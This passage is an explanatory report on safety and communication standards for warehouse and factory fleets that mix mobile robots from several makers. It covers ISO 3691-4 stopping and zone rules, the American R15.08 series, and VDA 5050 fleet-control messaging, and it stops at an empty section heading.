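# Safety and interoperability standards for mixed-vendor mobile robot fleets

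## What is a mixed-vendor robot fleet, and who takes part in running one?

Mobile robots are machines that move around a workplace without a driver, usually to carry goods. Factories use them to bring parts to assembly lines, warehouses to move pallets and bins, and hospitals to deliver linen and meals. Robots from two or more makers working in the same space form a mixed fleet. Two kinds of standards apply to such a fleet. Safety standards specify what each robot and each installation must do to protect people, while communication standards define the messages that let one maker's robots work with another company's software. Robots that are each safe, and perhaps even able to exchange messages, can still get in one another's way, and preventing this is much of the difficulty of running a mixed fleet.

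### AGVs and AMRs

Automated guided vehicles (AGVs), the older kind of mobile robot, follow predefined routes. Early models tracked a guide in the floor. Autonomous mobile robots (AMRs) plan their own paths. If someone leaves a pallet in the aisle, an AGV stops and waits until it is gone, while an AMR may find a way around it.

That flexibility makes AMRs somewhat less predictable. One company interviewed for the sponsored market report *AGV & AMR Robotics 2025* (Andersson, 2025) found AGVs easier for staff to understand, because they keep to fixed paths, and AMRs' reactions harder to predict.

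The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, follows an ISO vocabulary standard under which an AGV does not count as a robot, because it cannot determine its own path. IFR's *World Robotics* (2025) also calls "AMR" a marketing term that the ISO vocabulary does not define. The main international safety standard, ISO 3691-4, treats both AGVs and AMRs as "driverless industrial trucks", according to *ISO 3691-4:2023*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

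The American R15.08 safety standards use a third term, industrial mobile robot (IMR). ANSI (2023) lists three types: an AMR alone, an AMR with an attachment such as a roller table, and an AMR or AGV that carries a robot arm. IFR's *New U.S. Standard Sets the Bar for Industrial Mobile Robot Safety* explains that a plain AGV, which is not on the list, falls under an older American standard, B56.5. An AMR and a plain AGV that share an aisle in the United States can therefore fall under different safety standards.

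A robot's type also depends partly on how a site runs it. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), the current version of the German communication specification VDA 5050, separates "line-guided" from "freely navigating" robots. But a freely navigating robot must follow a set trajectory whenever the central software sends one, so an AMR run this way behaves much like an AGV.

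### Why one site ends up with several makes

The simplest reason for a site to mix vendors is that different jobs need different robots. Andersson tracks more than 600 vendors and sorts their products into three main types: tuggers that pull carts, low "turtles" that drive underneath a load, and automated forklifts. Long-established makers often specialise. One may handle only pallets and another may build only small carriers for loads under 300 kilograms, so a site that moves both pallets and bins may well buy from both.

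Fleets also become mixed over time, because customers often automate one section of a building and return for the next some years later, when another supplier may have the better offer. In *Mixed fleet orchestration*, Siemens, which sells software for such fleets, attributes the variety in car plants to these step-by-step upgrades. Some buyers also mix makes on purpose, or at least want to be able to. In *What is the VDA 5050?*, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), which leads the technical development of VDA 5050, says users adopt it to avoid depending on one supplier.

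It is harder to establish how common mixed fleets are. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) gives the best-known sales figure, 117,500 transport and logistics robots sold in 2025, 21% more than the year before. This figure fits the present purpose poorly because, under the definitions in IFR's 2025 edition, the category includes robots that deliver food in restaurants and parcels in the street but excludes pure AGVs. It also covers only a sample of 238 suppliers, and IFR does not scale it up to the whole industry.

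AGVs are still a large part of the mobile robot market. They brought in about a third of its revenue in 2024, and the research firm Interact Analysis expects them to bring in a fifth in 2030, according to Food Logistics' *Mobile Robots to Outpace Fixed Automation*. AGVs and AMRs will share floors for a long time, since a site that buys its first AMR does not immediately retire its old AGVs.

None of these figures is a count of robot brands per building. Interact Analysis' *Mobile Robot Buyer Survey 2024* (2024) comes closer, with answers from 300 buyers and users worldwide. Sharma, in *Supply Chain Customers Not Loyal to One Mobile Robot Brand or Type*, reports that respondents used 3.4 brands on average. But they preferred a single brand within a building, and only 8% said that VDA 5050 was or would soon be a requirement in their purchasing. Sharma infers that customers care little whether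 robots in one facility can work together.

*An Industrial Perspective on Multi-Agent Decision Making for Interoperable Robot Navigation* (van Duijkeren, Palmieri and colleagues, 2023), a paper by engineers at Bosch, estimates that a typical factory has 50 to 200 robots of four to eight types, often from different vendors. These estimates come from one company, which also builds such robots, but they are consistent with a report by the German research institute Fraunhofer IML, *Saying Goodbye to Communication Problems* (2024). It says that carmakers run many makes of robot and have long been unhappy that no common system could control them.

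The two accounts probably describe different customers. Andersson estimates that 90% of vendors depend on small projects, often with fewer than five or ten vehicles, and a buyer with six robots has little reason to want a second make. Mixed fleets seem to concern mainly large plants, especially car factories. The survey does not show how many buildings have a mixed fleet.

### The layers of control

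Van Duijkeren and colleagues describe robot fleet control as a stack of layers.

The bottom layer consists of the on-board safety functions, meaning those whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Typically, one or more certified laser scanners monitor a detection field around the robot, and the field changes with the robot's speed. If something enters the field, a dedicated safety controller slows or stops the robot, overriding any command from higher layers. This layer needs no information about who made an obstacle, so it responds to another vendor's robot as it would to a pallet or a person's shin, provided that the scanner detects it.

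The next task is navigation, in which the robot works out where it is, plans its motion up to about ten seconds ahead, and selects among simple manoeuvres such as yielding at a crossing or overtaking. AGVs rely on the safety scanner to brake for obstacles, while AMRs are meant to plan their motion so that nothing enters the scanner's detection field and triggers it.

Fleet control is the software that assigns orders to robots and manages their traffic. VDA's list of its minimum functions includes calculating routes for line-guided robots, sending robots to charge, communicating with doors and lifts, and resolving deadlocks, in which two or more robots each wait for another and none can proceed. Fleet control commonly manages traffic by giving one robot clearance for a stretch of route while the others wait. The simplest rule is first come, first served. Fleet control also plans much further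 ahead than the robot does, including routes for tasks that may start half an hour from now.

The top layer is the software that manages the building's operations, such as a warehouse management system or production planning software. It sends transport requests, such as moving a pallet to a particular machine before ten o'clock, and the layer below generally chooses the robot.

When fleet control predicts a conflict between two robots, one of them waits briefly. If no part of the system predicts it, the robots' scanners detect it at the last moment, and the two robots stop facing each other in a corridor, where nobody is hurt but both robots are stuck.

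### An example site and four ways to run it

The example site in this report is an invented warehouse. Vendor A supplied automated forklifts, which carry pallets along predefined routes. Vendor B supplied small AMRs, which carry bins and plan their own paths. Both vendors' vehicles use the main aisle, which runs from the loading dock past the racks. A side aisle crosses it halfway along, at the site's only crossing. The far end of the main aisle leads into a corridor too narrow for two vehicles to pass, and the corridor ends at a goods lift that serves the packing floor above. People on foot also use the main aisle, the crossing, the corridor and the lift.

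The user, meaning the company that runs the installation, can organise this floor in four ways.

**Separate areas for each vendor.** The forklifts get one part of the building and the AMRs another, so the two never meet. This is easy to reason about but wastes space and equipment. A 2023 proposal for an international communication standard, which the British trade association MTA circulated for comment, cites multi-storey sites that must set aside a lift for each vendor's robots. The example site has only one lift, so strict separation would confine one vendor's robots to a single floor.

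When a mixed fleet uses separate controls, each vendor's software directs its own robots and has no information about the others. This was the industry norm for a long time, and Fraunhofer IML describes AGV systems as standalone products, each with its maker's own control. In Forkliftaction's *Managing mixed fleets of materials handling equipment*, the head of one robot maker calls the result "islands of automation", with staff having to use several programs.

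At the example site, A's fleet control can book the narrow corridor for a forklift just as B's books it for an AMR coming the other way. Each booking is valid in its own system. According to the MTA proposal, a common complaint is that robots of different makes block each other's path and a person has to sort it out. Van Duijkeren and colleagues treat such older fleets much as they treat human-driven forklifts, as traffic outside their control that newer robots should avoid disturbing.

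**One fleet control for all makes.** A single program holds the map of the whole floor and keeps one booking list for the corridor. VDA 5050 is meant to make this possible by standardising the messages between fleet control and robots. In a public trial in Dortmund in April 2024, described by Fraunhofer IML, one control system ran eight robots from different manufacturers on a 500-square-metre test field. The institute's AGV specialist says even this was not possible a few years earlier. However, the trial used a small floor and cooperative vendors, so it doesn't show that one system could run a plant with 200 robots. The arrangement also changes what a customer buys. According to KIT, robots and fleet control no longer form an inseparable unit, so someone has to integrate them.

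**A coordinator above several fleet controls.** Each vendor keeps its own software, and a separate program coordinates their use of shared spaces. At the example site, the coordinator might manage only bookings for the crossing, the corridor and the lift, and leave the rest to A and B. Open-RMF, an open-source framework, follows this pattern, and commercial suppliers such as InOrbit offer it too. In Automated Warehouse's *How fleet management providers translate between AMR makers and end users*, an InOrbit executive says formal standards arrive slowly, which leaves firms like InOrbit to translate between systems in the meantime.

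Real facilities combine these arrangements. A plant may put its newer robots under one fleet control, keep a fifteen-year-old AGV line on its original software beside them, and fence off a third area.

### The parties and the rules

Four parties take part in running a mixed fleet. The robot maker designs and sells the robots, and the fleet control supplier provides the software that directs them. The integrator combines robots, software and building equipment into a working installation. The user operates the installation and usually employs the people who walk around in it. On a site with a single make of robot, one company may fill the first three roles. At the example site under one fleet control, the user may have separate contracts with vendor A, vendor B, a software company and an integrator. Andersson notes a rise in vendor-independent integrators, one of the market's responses to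 this complexity.

The R15.08 series is divided similarly. According to ANSI, Part 1 covers the robot as its manufacturer builds it, Part 2 covers adapting it to a particular site and operating it in a fleet, and Part 3, new in 2026, covers the user's responsibilities. No part is dedicated to the fleet control supplier.

The documents that these parties work with differ in how binding they are as well as in subject. A voluntary standard is developed by expert committees at a recognised standards body, and it binds a company only where a contract or a law requires it. An industry recommendation, such as VDA 5050, has even less formal standing. Two German associations, the VDA for the car industry and the VDMA for machine builders, publish VDA 5050 free of charge, and anyone may propose changes. VDA calls its use "optional and non-binding", but customers can make it compulsory in practice by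 refusing to buy robots that don't support it. A law, such as one on machinery or on an employer's duties, binds all companies within its scope.

| Document | Kind of rule | Subject | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4:2023 | International standard | Safety | AGVs and AMRs, with their control systems |
| R15.08, Parts 1 to 3 | American standard | Safety | Industrial mobile robots, from manufacture to use |
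| ISO 21423:2026 | International standard | Communication | Messages among robots, fleet managers and other equipment such as lifts and doors |
| VDA 5050, version 3.0.0 (2026) | Industry recommendation | Communication | Messages between a fleet control and its robots |

The ISO 21423 standard was published on 14 October 2026. It covers only workplaces where the people are working-age adults and the public has no access, and it excludes medical applications (ISO, 2026). It therefore does not cover a hospital corridor with patients and visitors, even if the robot there is the same model used in a warehouse.

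Neither communication document contains safety requirements. ISO 21423 explicitly excludes them, along with requirements for navigation. VDA 5050 also excludes methods of traffic management, so two fleet controls can both conform to it and still resolve the same deadlock differently, and one may do so badly. It also leaves open which of the four parties is responsible for planning, operation, maintenance or safety. At the example site, A, B, the software house and the integrator could all follow the recommendation in full without any of them having agreed to take responsibility for the corridor.

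## What must each robot be able to do to avoid hurting people?

A mobile robot can endanger people who have nothing to do with it by driving up to them, whereas a robot bolted to the floor endangers only people who come near it. Conference slides from A3 (2022), the American automation trade association, describe a mobile robot as a machine that carries its hazard zone with it.

ISO 3691-4 is the main standard for controlling this hazard. The current edition, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), applies to powered trucks that operate automatically, unless rails guide them or a person steers them by remote control. It is a "type-C" standard, one for a particular kind of machine, and its requirements take precedence over those of more general safety standards. It does not cover the additional hazards of freezers, explosive atmospheres, molten metal or areas open to the public, and it has no safety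 requirements for trailers. It also doesn't apply to trucks built before it came out in June 2023, so a mixed fleet can easily include robots built to different editions, or to EN 1525, a European standard from 1997.

### Stopping before contact

For person detection, EN 1525 required only that the sensor generate a signal that enabled the brakes to stop the truck. Under ISO 3691-4, the truck must stop before any rigid part of it or its load touches a stationary person. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a guide from a German testing company, explains that the maker now has to assess the whole system, including the brakes.

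The sensor can be a pressure-sensitive bumper, which triggers a stop on contact, or a "virtual bumper", typically a laser scanner, which works without contact. It has to detect people in the robot's path, which ISO defines as the area the robot sweeps with its load and any trailers. A bin that sticks out by 20 centimetres therefore makes the path 20 centimetres wider.

ANSI requires the truck's brakes to engage when the power fails or when the truck loses control of its speed or steering. The brakes must be able to stop the truck within the distance at which it can detect a person, under conditions that the maker specifies, such as speed, load, slope and floor friction.

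Stopping distance has two parts. The robot first keeps moving at full speed during its reaction time, while the scanner and the safety controller process the detection and the brakes engage. Then it slows down. For a speed v, a reaction time t and a constant deceleration a, the distance is:

v × t + v² / (2 × a)

A robot moving at 1.5 m/s (a brisk walking pace), with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1.0 m/s², travels 0.45 m before the brakes engage and 1.125 m while braking, 1.575 m in total. Its detection field must reach at least that far ahead, plus a margin for measurement error. The table below changes one condition at a time.

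| Condition | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s, deceleration 1.0 m/s² | 0.45 m | 1.13 m | 1.58 m |
| Speed halved to 0.75 m/s | 0.23 m | 0.28 m | 0.51 m |
| Speed raised to 2.0 m/s | 0.60 m | 2.00 m | 2.60 m |
| Robot and load together weigh half as much again, same braking force | 0.45 m | 1.69 m | 2.14 m |
| Downward slope of 3% | 0.45 m | 1.59 m | 2.04 m |
| Slippery floor halves the deceleration | 0.45 m | 2.25 m | 2.70 m |

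Speed matters most because braking distance grows with its square. AUVA's *Fahrerlose Transportsysteme und mobile Roboter* (2023), a guide from Austria's accident insurer, gives this as the reason mobile robots drive more slowly than human forklift drivers. The guide says they usually travel at up to about 2.0 m/s and brake gently, at around 0.5 m/s². With the same reaction time, a robot braking at that rate from 2.0 m/s needs 4.6 m to stop. Harder braking would shorten the distance but could make the load slip or the robot tip over.

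Suppose an installer sets the detection field at 1.6 m, just enough for the first row of the table, and someone spills oil in the aisle. A robot with no faults will detect a person at 1.6 m and apply its brakes on time, but it will still be moving at about 1.05 m/s when it reaches the person. MiR's *Safety functions overview*, from the manual for one of the Danish company's robots, states that the robot stops within its field if the payload, its centre of mass, its moment of inertia and the floor friction are all within specification.

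The requirement also applies only to people who are standing still. TÜV Rheinland points out that the standard excludes people who walk towards the truck or step sideways into its path. The robot in the first row needs 1.8 seconds to stop, and a person walking towards it at 1 m/s covers another 1.8 m in that time. The exclusion is understandable, because no brake can stop a moving machine in time if someone steps out directly in front of it, but it leaves a real risk at blind corners. The same calculation applies when another robot is approaching.

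### How reliable the safety functions must be

A robot that can stop in 1.6 m is still dangerous if its scanner or safety controller often breaks down. ISO 3691-4 therefore sets a minimum performance level for each safety function, on the ISO 13849-1 scale from a to e, where e is the strictest. The 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4 lists 27 safety functions, by TÜV Rheinland's count. *Safety on Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a white paper from the German safety equipment maker Pilz, gives the levels for the most important functions. The table compares them with the rates MiR publishes for one of its robots.

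| Safety function | Minimum level in the 2020 edition | MiR's rate of dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Braking control | d | not listed |
| Person detection | d | 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Emergency stop | d | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Overspeed detection | c | 2.82 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Hold-to-run control in manual mode | c | not listed |
| Load handling | b, often higher after a risk assessment | not listed |

ISO updated this chapter in 2023, so a maker has to check the levels against the current text.

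According to AUVA, level d means that the probability of a dangerous failure in any given hour is between one in ten million and one in a million. A million hours is about 114 years of continuous operation. A dangerous failure is one that stops the function from working, for example a fault that would prevent the robot from stopping for a person. It causes an injury only if someone needs the function before anyone notices the fault.

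These rates are per robot, so failures are more frequent across a fleet. MiR's figure for person detection works out to one dangerous failure per robot in about 155 years. A hundred such robots running around the clock would have one roughly every year and a half. This rate is calculated, not taken from accident records, but it shows that level d does not rule out failures.

A level depends on more than the failure rate. MiR lists each function's architecture, meaning how its circuits are arranged, beside its failure rate. MiR gives its overspeed detection level c and its speed monitor level d, although both have the same failure rate.

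A performance level describes how dependably the equipment does what its designers specified, not whether the safety function is right for the situation. A scanner can meet level d even if its field is too short for a wet floor, or if it is mounted too low to detect something that sticks out at chest height.

### Speed, stops, operating modes and warnings

The truck must stop if it exceeds its maker's rated speed. ANSI also requires the maker to monitor speed for stability, because a truck that is stable while cruising may tip over in an emergency stop. The load must stay in place during such a stop too, held by clamps, locks or end stops if necessary. Partly for this reason, the minimum level b for load handling is often too low, and Pilz advises raising it according to the load's weight, position and energy.

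The 2020 edition sets no performance level for steering, which TÜV Rheinland lists among the standard's limitations. It does require the brakes to come on if the steering control fails.

A protective stop starts automatically when a safety device detects something, while an emergency stop starts when a person presses a button. After a protective stop, MiR's robot resumes on its own two seconds after its detection field is clear, but after an emergency stop someone has to release the button and press restart. People also need to be able to reach a button in time. Pilz's *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023) reports that the current edition of the standard specifies maximum distances between the emergency stop devices on a truck.

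A truck can have a manual mode and a maintenance mode as well as an automatic mode. In manual mode, an operator controls all the truck's movements and may be the main protection against a collision, since the person-detection system can be off. AUVA therefore says that this mode must require a key or password, and that the truck may move only when the operator deliberately commands it. With a hold-to-run control, the truck stops when the operator lets go.

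ISO also has requirements for warning systems and for signs on the truck. In the design AUVA describes, the safety controller switches the indicators, brake light and horn as well as the drives and brakes. Warnings are most useful for people the stopping requirement doesn't cover, such as someone about to step out from behind a rack, who may hear the robot in time. They can't replace stopping, especially in a noisy plant.

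Manufacturers must then verify that the truck meets these requirements. The standard includes structural and dynamic tests, as well as tests for person detection and stability, including some on a tilting platform. An annex sets out how to verify each requirement. The standard also has rules for putting the truck into service, because a factory test cannot establish how the brakes perform on the customer's floor.

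### Why the same robot can be safe in one aisle and unsafe in another

Annex A of ISO 3691-4, a binding part of the standard, is about the floor on which the robot drives. Its tables link clearances, person detection, permitted speed, floor markings and restart rules, as Schmersal, another maker of safety equipment, summarises them. The annex uses four kinds of zone:

- An **operating zone** is any defined area in which a truck operates.
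- An **operating hazard zone** is a part of it in which a person can be exposed to a hazard, for example where clearances are small or where the truck picks up loads.
- A **restricted zone** is an enclosed space that keeps unauthorised people out.
- A **confined zone** is an enclosed space that keeps everyone out.

Clearance is the gap between the robot and a fixed structure such as a wall or rack. According to TÜV Rheinland's extract from the 2020 edition, a robot in a normal operating zone may drive at its full rated speed if it has more than 500 mm of clearance on both sides and ahead and its person detection is active. A gap that size presumably leaves room for a person to stand beside a passing robot without being crushed.

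Pilz gives the example of an aisle in a production hall where an AGV normally has 500 mm or more on each side. If a person steps into the middle of the aisle, the AGV has no room to pass and must stop. If the person stands near one side, the navigation software may find a way around that still leaves 500 mm everywhere, but the AGV may need to slow down and switch to a smaller detection field. If the way around takes the AGV to between 100 and 500 mm from the wall, that strip of floor must be an operating hazard zone, with warnings and signs, and the AGV may drive at no more than 1.2 m/s.

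Navigation software is not a safety function. It can propose any route, provided that the safety functions enforce the right speed and protective field on that route. Pilz says that someone must verify that they do.

The same thing can happen at the example warehouse without anyone stepping out. Suppose one of vendor B's AMRs drives along the main aisle at 1.5 m/s with 600 mm free on each side, until it reaches a new rack that narrows the gap to 300 mm on one side. Its scanner and brakes are the same, but here it should slow to 1.2 m/s, and the floor needs markings or extra warnings. If nobody updates the zones after installing the rack, the AMR passes it at full speed and could trap a person standing there. An overhanging load can also narrow the gap. A bin that sticks out 200 mm on one side reduces the clearance there from 600 mm to 400 mm.

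Robots sometimes have to dock at a conveyor or enter a narrow rack aisle with their person detection switched off, or "muted", because they would otherwise detect the structure and stop. With the wide clearances above, muting turns the area into an operating hazard zone and lowers the speed limit to 0.3 m/s. At that speed, with the reaction time and braking used earlier, the robot stops in 13.5 centimetres. Muting in the wrong place would be dangerous, so AUVA says the robot's position must be secured to level d at these points. An ordinary navigation system that is usually accurate does not meet this requirement by itself.

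Other hazards come from the building and are not shown in the robot's certificate. Pilz mentions blind corners, manually driven forklifts, emergency exits that a stopped robot might block, objects that the sensors cannot detect, and floors that make braking less effective.

The user and the installer can declare several hazard zones and accept slower driving, or keep clearances wide and let the robot stop whenever something is in the way. They can also fence an area off. According to Pilz, the 2023 edition's conditions for driving faster in restricted zones include a detailed hazard assessment and additional protective measures.

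This takes more work in a mixed fleet because the right zone depends on the robot as well as the floor. Vendor A's forklift carrying a wide pallet may have too little clearance in an aisle where vendor B's small AMR has plenty. A zone plan made for one vendor's robots therefore has to be checked again for the other's, even if both conform to ISO 3691-4.

### What the tests use as a person

The usual test objects are two cylinders. Norcross, Bostelman and Falco (2015), of the American standards institute NIST, describe the versions in EN 1525 and the 2012 edition of the American standard B56.5 in *Automated Guided Vehicle Bumper Test Method Development*. One cylinder, 200 mm in diameter and 600 mm long, lies across the robot's path. The other, 70 mm in diameter and 400 mm high, stands upright. The researchers take the first to represent the torso or upper leg of a person lying down and the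 second to represent a standing person's lower leg, although neither standard says so. TÜV Rheinland's outline of the 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4 also lists two tests, A and B, which appear to continue this approach.

The cylinders are sensible targets for a scanner that monitors a flat area just above the floor. A robot that detects a 70 mm post should detect most legs. But neither cylinder reaches higher than 400 mm in its test position, so a robot that passes the tests may still fail to detect a person who leans into the aisle from a ladder.

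A robot with a bumper stops only after contact, and the standards limit the force of that contact. Norcross and colleagues found that these limits differed widely. The American standard allowed 134 newtons. EN 1525 allowed an actuating force of 750 newtons on the lying cylinder and 250 on the upright one. Injury criteria from a German occupational safety institute, which many experts consider too cautious, set the limit for sustained pressure at 210 newtons on the back and 140 on the lower leg. Neither standard gave a source for its values.

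The NIST team also tested a flexible plastic bumper in impacts from different directions. In head-on impacts, the forces stayed well below the limits in the standards. At angles of more than about 30 degrees, the bumper's switch did not detect the collision. In side impacts close to where the bumper joined the vehicle, the switch did not trigger within the load limit of the test rig. The team tested only one bumper design, but the results show that a bumper that passes a head-on test can still miss a collision when the vehicle is turning. The team suggested that standards should include tests at different angles and speeds.

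Other tests use more lifelike targets. Japan's labour ministry, MHLW, has a protocol for robots that follow a worker. It uses a mannequin in work trousers, which is pulled at 2 m/s and then stops suddenly. The robot passes if it stops at least 30 centimetres away. This is closer to what happens at work than a cylinder on the floor, but it covers only this kind of robot.

People are less well protected from forks and raised loads. The requirement to stop before contact applies to all rigid parts of the truck and its load, including forks that stick out in front. But a scanner near the floor may not detect an obstacle at the height of the fork or load. Tests with the cylinders do not reveal this problem, because the cylinders lie or stand on the floor. AUVA recommends three-dimensional obstacle detection where forklifts also drive, to prevent collisions with raised loads.

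The tests described here do not use other moving robots as targets. A scanner will respond to another robot if part of it enters the detection field, but the tests do not show whether two moving robots can both stop in time, or whether one can detect the other's raised fork.

### The next edition of ISO 3691-4

Work on a new edition began in December 2023, according to *Industrial trucks* (2023), a project notice from the German standards body DIN. The Albanian standards body DPS (2026) records that a twelve-week international vote on the draft opened on 17 June 2026. The draft may still change, and the 2023 edition remains the published one.

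The draft addresses several of the gaps above. According to DIN's *Flurförderzeuge* (2026), it covers blind spots caused by forks and by the scissor mechanism of a lifting table. It includes tests for detection at the side of the truck and for detecting people while the truck drives a curve or turns on the spot, where a straight-line test is least informative. A new section covers trucks in very narrow aisles.

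Some of the draft's changes matter especially for fleets. One section covers what happens when communication fails, and another covers a stop function with an external interface, which would presumably let equipment outside the truck stop it. Annex A, which used to cover preparing operating zones, now sets requirements for integrating trucks into a site and has its own table of performance levels. The draft also includes a method for showing that a localisation system is reliable enough to manage clearances at level b. If these parts survive the vote, the standard will treat the building and the truck's surroundings much more as part of the safety system.

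### The American standards

R15.08-1, the part of the American series that covers the robot itself, dates from 2020. According to ANSI, the 2026 version reaffirms it with no technical differences. ISO, by contrast, revised its own standard in 2023 and then began another revision.

The standard divides industrial mobile robots into three types. Type A is a plain AMR, type B has an attachment and type C has a robot arm. Each addition brings hazards that the driving base lacks. An attachment such as a roller table can trap fingers or drop a load. An arm can reach beyond the area that the base's scanners protect, and it can hurt someone even when the base is still.

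The manufacturer must document a "specified operating environment" in which the robot operates with acceptable risk. This partly serves the same purpose as the zones in ISO 3691-4, since it makes a robot's safety depend on where it works. The manufacturer must also pass on "information for use" to the integrator and eventually the user, whose duties are in the other parts of the series. The guidance is mainly for structured or semi-structured industrial sites where people are trained in how to behave around the robots. ANSI interprets "industrial" to include laboratories and pharmaceutical sites as well as factories and warehouses.

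B56.5 is the older standard for plain AGVs. Its full title, as ASTM (2023) cites it, also includes the automated functions of vehicles that normally have a human driver. The standard can therefore cover a forklift that can move by itself as well as with a driver.

If the example warehouse were in the United States, vendor A's forklifts would be built to B56.5 and vendor B's AMRs to R15.08-1, so the user could not assume that they had passed the same tests. A buyer who wants a common standard can ask both vendors to also conform to ISO 3691-4, which covers both kinds of robot, and can specify the edition in the contracts.

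## How does one controller direct robots from several makers?

VDA 5050 defines the messages between one fleet control system and any number of robots from any maker. ISO 3691-4 is a safety standard and does not define how a robot receives its orders, so vendor A's forklifts and vendor B's AMRs can both conform to it and still need separate control software. At the example warehouse, a single program could use VDA 5050 messages to direct both vendors' vehicles through the crossing, but the program's supplier would have to decide which vehicle goes first.

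### Versions since 2019

The two German associations behind VDA 5050 published the first version in August 2019 and a revision, 1.1, in July 2020. In June 2021, the head of BlueBotics, which sells its own fleet software, wrote in *VDA 5050 explained* that the revision covered only commands and could not describe a vehicle, such as whether it had a fork or how high it could lift. BlueBotics expected that feature to take another two to three years, but version 2.0.0 added it in early 2022 as a vehicle factsheet. Power Progress' *VDA 5050 2.0.0 for AGVs is launched* also describes the first live test, in Dortmund in 2021, in which six vehicles from different makers drove under another company's control software.

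| Version | Date | Main content or additions |
|---|---|---|
| First version | August 2019 | A common format for commands to AGVs |
| 1.1 | July 2020 | Revision of the first version |
| 2.0.0 | January 2022 | Factsheet, new rules for accepting orders |
| 2.1.0 | May 2024 | Corridors in which a robot may steer around obstacles, a chapter on maps |
| 3.0.0 | March 2026 | Zones, shared paths, translated error messages, a power-saving mode |

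The last three dates are those on the documents, and publication could come later. For example, VDA's *Mobile robots for internal material transport* (2024) announced version 2.1.0 only in August. In the same announcement, a BMW logistics planner says that the company requires VDA 5050 for the new AGVs it is integrating, and that this makes integration faster, cheaper and less risky. BMW gives no figures for these benefits, and it has chaired the working group for several years.

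Version 3.0.0 took three years and 32 workshops, according to *VDA 5050 3.0.0 Is Here* (Kuehn, 2026), a report from a robot software company on the core team. Kuehn says the team removed long-standing ambiguities that had led companies to implement the same text differently. The public could comment on a draft until 6 February 2026, according to VDMA's *Mobile Robots*, and the associations adopted the final version on 17 February. That left only eleven days for a final check of about a hundred pages, and a few contradictions remain in the text.

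A change in the first digit of the version number typically means that old and new software are incompatible, for example because the new version has extra mandatory fields. A robot built for version 2 may therefore need an update, or a fleet control that can handle both versions. VDA's *Industry 4.0 and intralogistics* no longer recommends the older versions, and nobody develops them further. This is awkward for mixed fleets, since robots often stay in service longer than the two years between versions 2.1.0 and 3.0.0. VDA currently plans no version 4.0.0, though, so buyers may not face another such change soon.

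### Messages over MQTT

Fleet control and robots communicate through MQTT, a common messaging protocol. Each program publishes messages on named channels called topics, and a central server called the broker forwards them to every program subscribed to those topics. For a robot built by KIT with the serial number 0001, VDA suggests the topic `vda5050/v3/KIT/0001/order`. The messages are in JSON, a text format with named fields.

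Five topics are mandatory. Fleet control publishes orders on one and commands for immediate execution, such as a pause, on another. The robot publishes its state on a third and its factsheet on a fourth, and the fifth shows whether the robot is still connected. Three optional topics carry frequent position updates, zones, and fleet control's answers to robots' requests.

Every topic except the connection topic uses MQTT's "best effort" delivery, in which the sender transmits a message once and gets no confirmation. This keeps network traffic low, but an order can be lost without producing an error message. Many of the rules below exist because of this.

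### Setting up the fleet

Before a robot can take its first order, someone has to configure both the robot and the fleet control by hand. The factsheet helps with this by listing the robot's dimensions, top speed, maximum deceleration with a full load, the loads it can carry and the actions it can perform. It can also include outlines of the robot's safety fields at different speeds.

The factsheet also lists the optional parts of VDA 5050 that the robot supports. A robot that receives an optional field it cannot process must reject the whole order rather than ignore the field, because the field might contain a height limit. Fleet control therefore has to tailor its orders to each type of robot.

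Makers can also define their own actions if none of the predefined ones fits, and fleet control then has to use them. A fleet control that already directs vendor A's forklifts may need new software for an unusual attachment on vendor B's AMRs, even though both vendors follow VDA 5050.

The routes come from outside VDA 5050. If vendor A's integrator has drawn the forklifts' tracks in its own planning tool and the user then buys a fleet control from another company, that company needs the same tracks. The integrator can pass them on in the Layout Interchange Format (LIF), a file format that VDMA published in March 2024 for this purpose. Without such a file, the operator can enter the routes manually. Someone also has to define the loading stations, chargers, waiting positions, doors and lifts on the route network.

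All robots on a site must report their positions in one shared coordinate system, with a separate map for each floor. When a robot takes the goods lift, it disappears from one floor's map and reappears at the lift on the other's. Fleet control can instruct robots to download a new map and switch to it, which is useful after somebody installs a rack. Fleet control is also responsible for ensuring that each robot uses the right version.

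### Orders, base and horizon

An order describes a route as a series of nodes, which are points on the floor, and edges, which connect them. An edge can have a speed limit or a maximum height for the robot and its load. A node can have an action, such as picking up a pallet. Fleet control holds the complete network and sends each robot only the part it needs, leaving out any edges that robot is not allowed to use.

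Fleet control marks each node and edge of a robot's planned route as released or not released. The released part is called the base, and the robot may drive it now. The unreleased part is called the horizon. The robot must stop at the last node of the base, called the decision point, unless fleet control has extended the base by then.

VDA gives an example with five nodes named f, d, g, b and h. Fleet control releases f, d and g, so g is the decision point. Before the robot reaches g, fleet control sends an update that starts with g, releases b and h, and adds a new node, i, as the horizon. The robot uses the repeated node to join the new part of the route to the old. The next update starts with h. If the network loses the earlier update, the robot's base still ends at g when the next one arrives, so the robot rejects it instead of driving a route with a piece missing.

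VDA 5050 lets fleet control change the horizon at any time but forbids changes to the base, so that two robots are not sent to the same place. Suppose fleet control withdrew node d from one robot's base and gave it to another robot. The message might reach the first robot too late, or not at all, and fleet control could not tell which. Both robots might then drive towards d with valid orders. Fleet control must therefore assume that a robot has already driven every part of the route released to it.

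Fleet control can still cancel an order, but it can't rely on the cancellation arriving, because the message travels over the same unreliable network. A freely navigating robot must stop as soon as possible after receiving a cancellation, while a line-guided robot may continue to the next node where it can stop.

Fleet control must choose how much route to release to a robot at once. This released stretch is called the base. A robot driving at 1.5 m/s with 40 metres of base can continue for about 27 seconds without a new message, but fleet control cannot give any of the base still ahead of it to another robot. With 10 metres of base, more of the aisle stays available, but the robot reaches the end of its base in less than seven seconds and has to stop if an update is late. To avoid unnecessary braking, a robot whose base is running short can request more by setting a field in its state message.

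BlueBotics's own software gives vehicles all the data for a mission at the start, so they depend less on the site's Wi-Fi. VDA 5050 permits something similar, since an order can consist entirely of "base", the part of the route a robot is cleared to drive. Clearing the whole route at once seems sensible for a robot alone in a long hall, but at a busy crossing it would reserve space long before the robot needed it.

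### What the robot reports

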